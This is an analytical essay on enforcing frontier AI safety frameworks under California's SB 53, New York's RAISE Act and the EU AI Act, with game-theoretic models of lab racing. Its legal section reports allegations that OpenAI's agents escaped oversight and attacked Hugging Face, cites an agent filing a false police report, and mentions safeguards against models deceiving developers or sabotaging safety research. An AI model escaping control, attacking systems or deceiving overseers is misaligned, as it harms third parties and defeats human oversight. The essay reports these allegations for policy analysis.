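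Thomas thinks that Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier mattered significantly more for recruitment than its safety policy did. If he is right, the vaguer promise helped Anthropic recruit more and was easier to deny afterward. A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously in the first place.

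The reputational penalty for breaking commitments gives a cautious lawyer a good argument for publishing goals instead. Mowshowitz reads Karnofsky as treating the anger over Anthropic's policy change as another reason to avoid hard commitments, and objects that this anger was "exactly the enforcement mechanism". Habryka observes that if Anthropic misses one of its new goals, he cannot accuse it of breaking a commitment, because it said in advance that the goals are not commitments.

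Specific promises also have benefits that vague ones lack. They can persuade a skeptical recruit or legislator because breaking them could embarrass the company. Inside the company, they give staff a fixed target, and Anthropic's expensive protections against misuse for weapons are the best evidence that this can work. By Anthropic's own account, its policy also prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs. Anthropic enjoyed these benefits for more than two years, and the damage from ending the promise is too small to measure. Even a selfish company could decide from that record that a specific promise is worth making.

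A company might make a safety promise expecting to drop it. A harsher public reaction to broken promises would discourage this, but it would also make vague language safer by comparison. Reputation can encourage companies to make specific promises and keep them, but only if people also penalize vagueness, for example by refusing to give a company credit for safety until it says what it will do and when. Company safety ratings partly do this by giving thin frameworks lower scores. Legal liability for false statements also encourages vagueness, because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

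## What existing law can punish

Before 2026, no American law in force was written specifically to punish a developer for breaking its own safety framework. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, lets the state's attorney general sue a large developer for failing to follow the framework it published. New York will have the same power from January 1, 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer or order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market.

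Some governments can therefore now punish a breach. But the two state laws let each company write the rule it must follow, so neither meets all five tests of an external enforcer.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
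| What they must publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of training data; the Code of Practice adds a summary of the safety framework where needed |
| Is it an offence to break one's own framework? | Yes | Yes | Not in itself, but the company must reduce systemic risk whatever it has promised |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new state office for filings and rules | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
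| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Can the enforcer stop a release over safety? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

### California

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on companies in this group that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law doesn't cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are, so it will cover fewer frontier models if developers learn to train equally capable ones with fewer operations.

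A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could request it.

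The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. This threshold is lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law doesn't define a violation, so a court would have to decide whether six weeks of noncompliance is one violation or forty-two. The number matters because the maximum penalty per violation, $1 million, is very little to these companies. If launching a model early is worth $1 billion, as in the earlier example, the state would have to prove a thousand violations and win the maximum for each to take the gain away.

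Legislators had considered stronger terms. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added an exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and, to meet opponents' concerns, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The first public accusation came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at that level in case a model deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. OpenAI answered that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes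 watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI also acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure this independence and relied on proxy tests.

Before 2026, OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework would have been final. Under SB 53, a court can decide what the framework meant, but only if the attorney general brings a case. His office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and he does not appear to have sued over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office has been preparing for this kind of work. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain describe its plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

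### New York and the federal challenge

New York first passed a much stricter law than the one it will enforce. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature approved in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. That rule would have let a court decide whether a model was safe enough. The bill as introduced also required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

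Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with one that mostly follows California's law and removed the ban on unreasonably risky models.

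The final version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still somewhat stronger than SB 53. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, to run the law. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements, so New York can update part of the law without new legislation.

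New York also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a license, but the law gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The federal government may try to block both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes several ways the order challenges them, including a role for the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration needs Congress to override the laws or a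 court to strike them down. California's legislators prepared for an override by Congress by stating that SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. They also let the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, provided it is at least as strict.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act instead requires a company that provides one of the most advanced models to assess and reduce its systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole, so the company can't comply just by writing a weak framework and following it. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

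Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework and agree to implement it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, but it remains subject to the act and can expect more requests for information than the others. If a signatory breaks its own framework, that is evidence that it may not be meeting its legal duty, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of the act itself, or of an order made under it, before imposing a fine.

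The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds noncompliance or a serious systemic risk, it can require stronger safeguards or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, the latter power being confirmed in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, which by Christoph's estimate would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet.

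If a company offers commitments during talks with the AI Office about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. This less noticed power may be more useful, because the company could then no longer drop the commitments by revising its framework, as it can under American law.

The Commission has said technical talks with companies remain its "first tool of choice". In the four months since its powers took effect, it does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered one to withdraw a model. That is too short a time to conclude much. When the EU began enforcing its rules for very large online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened formal proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Its team for advanced AI models is small, and Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that it grow to at least 160 people by 2030.

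A European order also has limits. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so officials might not act until people are already using the model. They can keep it off the European market, but they cannot stop the company from selling it elsewhere, and a recall would do little about copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

### Lowering the standard before a release

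California can punish a company for being dishonest about its framework or not following it, but not for having a framework that is too weak. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed without violating it.

Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge until outside testers have tried for 40 hours to get past its safeguards and failed. On March 1, testers get through in six hours. On March 3, the company replaces the 40-hour rule with a promise to use safeguards it judges adequate. It releases the model on March 4, with a report that describes the test accurately. On April 2, it publishes the new framework and explains that a fixed number of hours had proved too rigid.

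The attorney general would probably have no case under SB 53, even though the company changed its rule without making the model any safer. The company followed the framework in force on the day of the release, told the truth about the test, and published the change with a justification within the 30 days the law allows. If it had released the model on March 2, it would have broken its own framework and risked a penalty of up to $1 million. It would also have risked a penalty if it had changed the rule but falsely claimed that the safeguards had survived the test.

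The company's position is weakest for the four weeks after the release, when its website still showed the 40-hour rule. The attorney general could argue that this misled anyone who read it. The company would reply that the law gave it until April 2 to publish the new text. Publishing it on March 3 would have avoided the argument but would not have protected the public any better.

The AI Office could do more in the same case. It could ask for the test results, run its own evaluation and require better safeguards, because editing the framework did not change the company's duty to reduce systemic risk. The company would argue that its safeguards were adequate, and the dispute could take a long time, but an outsider would judge it.

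Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Even if its policy had counted as its framework under California law, the state could have asked only for the new text and a justification, and Anthropic had published both.

### One document for the law and another for the rest

Anthropic now explicitly describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework". It says in the policy that the document may satisfy some legal requirements, but that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI similarly separates its Preparedness Framework from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators. In the latter, OpenAI designates the document as its framework under California law and says it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements".

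OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework define their top biological risk tiers similarly, but only the Preparedness Framework, which calls that tier Critical, commits OpenAI to halting development. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the company promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

The legal document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without the required safeguards, it would violate the Preparedness Framework but might not violate the document that California can enforce.

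The split would also have changed the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project based its accusation on a rule in the Preparedness Framework that links high cyber ability to safeguards against misaligned behavior. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such rule, and its tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory". A watchdog making the same complaint today would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework is legally binding.

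OpenAI writes that its Preparedness Framework and the framework it publishes under California's SB 53 "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases. A lawyer could argue that this makes at least those details part of the framework the law requires. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, so a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could still be liable. California probably can't punish a company for openly departing from its voluntary policy.

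Both companies have reasonable grounds to keep two documents. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 casualties, whereas Anthropic uses the term for threats to human existence or world stability. OpenAI wants the Preparedness Framework to cover dangerous models regardless of how much computing went into them. A single document would have to cover several legislatures' definitions as well as the company's own, and would probably be less clear.

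Still, the arrangement gives lawyers more control over the promises that matter in court. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which updates it needs. The company presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but does not say that the committee must approve them.

### Laws that were not written for AI

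California's largest case so far relies on much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, 2026).

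The California Attorney General's Office gives the state's account in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

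Bonta based the suit on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not on SB 53. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second lets the state act against a danger to the community. Neither requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a judge can order a company to change its conduct under either one. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only a fine. SB 53 could still support the suit, because a business practice that violates another statute can count as unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

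If the state wins, it will show that a developer can be liable for unsafe testing whatever its framework contains. That would come closer to enforcing an adequate level of safety than SB 53 does. But a judge would set the standard after the harm, for one company, under laws that give little guidance on how to contain an AI agent.

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they can show they lost money or property. In November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, an AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want a court order. They could not have sued for SB 53's penalty themselves.

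Investors gained a separate claim when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to make it accurate, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a company told investors that it always applied its safety framework, and its share price collapsed when they learned otherwise, the damages could far exceed $1 million.

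Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If a company broke its framework, released a dangerous model early and saw its share price rise, its investors would have no loss to recover. Vague claims are also hard to sue over, because courts often treat a phrase such as "committed to safety" as corporate optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on.

The terms of OpenAI's restructuring are more unusual, because they bind a single company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's nonprofit parent, so in October 2025 the company needed them not to oppose its plans. The terms they obtained protect the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. On safety and security issues, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also notify the attorneys general of significant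 changes to its governance.

OpenAI cannot quietly edit these terms the way it can edit its framework. The states can insist that the committee keep its power to stop a model, but the committee still decides whether to use it.

### Employees who report to the state

SB 53 also helps an engineer who thinks the chief executive has approved a weak safety argument but who has no breach of company policy to report. If the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, they can go to the attorney general or a federal authority even if the company has broken no rule.

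An employer can't use a contract to prevent such a report, or retaliate against the employee for making it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

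SB 53's whistleblower protection also covers only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Making frameworks enforceable helps them, because an employee who reports a breach of the legal framework is now reporting a violation of state law. SB 53 does not protect someone who takes a warning to a newspaper, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

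### Whether liability makes promises weaker

Like the fear of bad publicity, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. The state would find it much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing than a promise of 40 hours of outside testing. OpenAI's legal document fits this pattern, since it leaves out the clearest instruction in its voluntary one.

The fine itself can't explain much of this effect. If $1 million is too small to stop a company from breaking a promise, it is also too small to stop the company from making one. Companies probably worry more about the lawsuit, because investigators could read internal messages and a judge could publicly find that the company had broken a safety law. That risk deters companies from breaking promises as well as from making them, and it is too early to tell which effect is larger.

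Supporters of a legal minimum can reply that it stops companies from silently abandoning their promises. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments failed to produce a framework and faced no penalty. A company covered by SB 53 can't do that. It also can't publish a framework and ignore it, or remove the difficult parts without telling anyone. It has to publish the change and give a reason, and employees and legislators can hold a poor reason against it.

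This reply is right about the legal document, although SB 53 sets no standard for how good the reason must be. It is much weaker for the voluntary one. If a company keeps its most demanding promises in a separate policy, California's 30-day rule may not apply when it withdraws them, and the public depends on the company to announce changes voluntarily. Unlike a voluntary promise, the legal minimum also binds the company's large competitors.

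## The incentive when a rival with weaker commitments can deploy first

A developer that holds a model back can lose customers to a competitor that releases a similar one. A law covering every large developer can reduce this risk, but voluntary frameworks differ in strength, and the company with the weakest one is free to release its model first.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down only if the others did.

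Companies face a collective-action problem if each does better by not restraining itself, even though all would do better if all restrained themselves. Whether AI developers are in this position depends on how much they gain by deploying first and how much they would lose in an accident.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model whose safeguards are not ready. Each can release its model now or wait until the safeguards are ready. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

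If both companies make the same choice, each earns 5 in sales. If only one ships, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. An accident would hurt both companies, through new rules or public anger at the whole industry. The expected loss to each is 0 if both hold, 2 if one ships and 4 if both ship. Subtracting these losses from sales gives the payoffs, with A's first:

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
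| A holds | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A ships | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 6 by shipping and 5 by holding. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and 0 by holding. Shipping is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both ship and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both held.

Shipping early doesn't increase total sales, which are 10 whatever the companies do. It moves 3 in sales from the rival to the shipper and adds 2 to each company's expected losses. The shipper ignores the rival's losses, so it counts a net gain of 1.

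A published promise doesn't change these payoffs. If A promises to hold and B believes it, B still gets 6 by deploying and only 5 by holding. If B deploys, A gets nothing for keeping its promise.

Now suppose that accidents are more costly, with an expected loss to each company of 4 if one ships and 6 if both do:

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| A ships | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

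A now prefers to hold if B holds, and to ship if B ships. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Each company will hold without the threat of a penalty if it has good enough reason to believe that the other will too.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that a company should cooperate if doing so has a higher expected payoff than defecting, given the probability *p* that the other company cooperates. In the stag hunt, this means 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above one half. A should therefore hold if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, no probability is high enough, because the expected payoff is 5*p* for holding and 5*p* + 1 for shipping.

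People who disagree about the danger can therefore disagree about which game the companies are playing. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the usual label and includes sliders for readers to enter their own probability of doom. This is a sensible approach because the two games in the example differ only in the expected harm from accidents.

But a greater danger doesn't always make a company more willing to hold. Suppose a single reckless release would cause the whole catastrophe, so the loss is the same whether one company ships or both do. If B ships, A suffers that loss either way, so A compares only its sales, which are 5 if it ships and 2 if it holds. A would ship even if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse. The danger can give A a reason to join a mutual pause, but not to pause alone. Companies usually have good reason to delay a risky investment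 that they can't reverse, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* points out that waiting doesn't protect a company from a rival's mistake if the mistake ruins everyone.

### Adding a fine

An external enforcer can change the prisoner's dilemma by fining any company that ships before its safeguards are ready. Shipping is worth 1 more than holding whatever the rival does, so a fine deters it only if the fine times the chance of detection is more than 1. A fine of 2 is too small if the enforcer catches 40% of violations, because the expected fine is 0.8. At 60% detection, the expected fine is 1.2, and holding becomes the better choice. An enforcer that caught only 10% would need a fine above 10. Damage to a company's reputation can work as a kind of fine, imposed by customers or employees.

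The fine has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A waits while B releases, and the payoffs are 0 for A and 6 for B. California's SB 53 could lead to this outcome, because if A's framework forbids an early release and B's allows it, the state can fine only A.

### When future rounds can replace the fine

Developers release new models repeatedly, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose A holds until B ships early, then ships early itself in every round after that. By shipping early, B gains 1 in the current round but loses 4 in each later round, when it gets 1 instead of 5.

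Let δ be the weight that B gives to each round compared with the one before. It is lower if B is impatient or doubts that there will be another round. All the later rounds together have a weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good as shipping if 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. An established company would rarely value next year's profits at less than a fifth of this year's, so it would usually meet this condition.

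The longer A takes to detect cheating, the more B must value future rounds for retaliation to deter it. If A needs *k* rounds to notice that B has cheated, B collects its extra 1 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.2. B must then give the next round a weight of at least 0.45 if detection takes two rounds, 0.67 if four and 0.85 if ten. Companies can see a rival's release the day it happens, but it is much harder for them to see whether the rival shortened its tests or sped up its internal research. Retaliation is therefore less likely to deter those shortcuts.

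The chance of a decisive win can remove the incentive to hold altogether. Suppose B has some chance of gaining a permanent lead by shipping while A holds, and would then earn 6 in every round. If that chance is 50%, B prefers holding only if it weights the next round at least 0.4 times as much as the current one. At 80%, B's average payoff in later rounds is 5, the same as from mutual restraint, so B would ship however patient it was.

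Enforcing safety through retaliation also puts the public at risk, because one company punishes another by releasing unsafe models of its own. A company might retaliate because it misread a rival's action, and Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness is useful because such a mistake could otherwise leave both companies stuck in distrust.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

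Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), and teams choose full safety if that value exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

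Knowing more about capabilities usually makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows every team's capability. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that cut safety is then less likely to win.

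The teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. The firms face no danger while the more advanced one stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

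The outcome depends on the hazard, a measure of how likely a disaster is per unit of time if the firms race:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, the safe pace is stable and permanent racing is not.

If *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no collective-action problem. Between 0.5 and 1, both would prefer the safe pace, but if each expects the other to race, both will. This middle range is much like the stag hunt. The threat of a future race can keep the firms at the safe pace only if each earns more when both hold back than when both race.

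Restraint is harder when firms can't see each other's progress. If a firm sees its rival's work only when the rival deploys it, the rival can race in secret and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, firms may keep to the safe pace only if the delay before they see each other's work is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's, could shorten that delay.

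This result and the 2013 finding that secrecy is safer can both hold, because the two models are about different uses of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how close the race is and has no later chance to respond to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns that its rival has sped up while there is still time to react. An evaluator who reported only whether each company was keeping to an agreed pace might let companies respond to cheating without revealing how close the race is.

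Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot resume once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be one that never stops. If trust is low, even two sensible firms race until disaster strikes. If it is high, they will very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting to see the other stop first.

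### Voluntary promises with punishment attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more hopeful result. It simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the model, safe development is slower and costs more, but a developer that wins by unsafe development may suffer a setback and lose everything it gained.

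If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the chance of a setback is between about 33% and 78%, individual developers have an incentive to take the risk even though safety would be better for the group. Above that range, developers choose safety anyway. Below it, taking the risk is better for the group, and punishing every unsafe developer would suppress useful innovation.

Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to promise safety, and punishing only those who break the promise, by slowing them down. Other developers or an outside institution can do the punishing. In the simulations, risk-takers who make no promise do well when the danger is low. In much of the range where interests conflict, the most successful developers keep their promises and punish partners who break theirs. If punishing sets the punisher back too much relative to the harm it does,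 some developers who promise safety and then ignore it survive.

In the simulations, agreements work mainly because a developer that breaks one automatically loses speed. Companies that break their AI safety frameworks face no such automatic penalty. The simulated agreements also take effect only if both sides sign, and the most successful developers stop being safe when the other side refuses. Most importantly, a setback in the simulations hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the finding that risk-taking can be good for the group doesn't apply to an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic.

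### More than two companies

Trust is harder to maintain with several rivals. Suppose that in the stag hunt a single early release removes the benefit of restraint for everyone, so A should hold back only if there is more than a 50% chance that every rival will too. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 64% with two rivals, 51% with three and 41% with four. Real companies watch each other and would not decide independently, so they might all hold back or all release early.

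*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms put a larger share of resources into speed when the same total is split among more of them. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

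Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
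|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but keeps the full benefit of arriving sooner. It will delay another month only if doing so removes at least 33 times as much risk as a common rule would require. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve.

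These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the reward for a head start high enough to make them do so, so the importance of the prize is partly built into the model. If a head start were half as decisive, the three labs would spend only 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

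### Unequal commitments

In the examples so far, both companies face the same losses from an accident. Suppose instead that A fears the larger losses of the stag hunt and B only the smaller ones of the prisoner's dilemma. B will ship regardless of what A does. A would hold if B did, but it knows B won't, so it ships as well and gets −1 instead of −2. One less worried company is enough to start a race, even if the other is willing to cooperate. An enforcer could stop the race by fining B alone, because A wants to hold once B does. Voluntary frameworks are more likely to bind A, because the companies most worried about accidents have the most reason to bind themselves.

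*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about this incentive from an experiment with 338 people. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%.

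The researchers predicted that players would choose more safely with a 90% limit than with a 60% one, but found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on how the data were analyzed. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their main predictions had failed. The players also were not running companies or risking a shared disaster. But if developers behave at all similarly, one company's early release could make its rivals less careful even when the danger to them hasn't changed.

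One response to unequal commitments is for every company to sign the same agreement. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so each lab still gains as much by going faster. In the model, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, and would lower it further if the labs did not also race faster.

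A voluntary safety accord could matter even without an enforcer if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to keep its commitments as long as the others do. Regular meetings and outside audits might then give each company more reason to trust the others. But a company could not learn from an audit of a rival's safety controls whether that rival was about to deploy.

### Harm to people outside the race

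An accident could also hurt people who have no say in the companies' decisions. Suppose outsiders bear all of its costs and sales are the same as before. The companies then get 5 each whether both hold or both ship, and a lone shipper gets 8 while the other gets 2. Both will ship, which leaves the public with a serious problem. But since the companies do as well as if both had held, they have no collective-action problem and no reason to negotiate a way out.

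Industry self-regulation depends on companies having something to lose. Askell and colleagues compare a race to the bottom on safety with a price war. A price war is also a collective-action problem for companies, but it benefits their customers. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end price wars, so developers that agree to slow down may have to show that they are protecting the public and not their profits.

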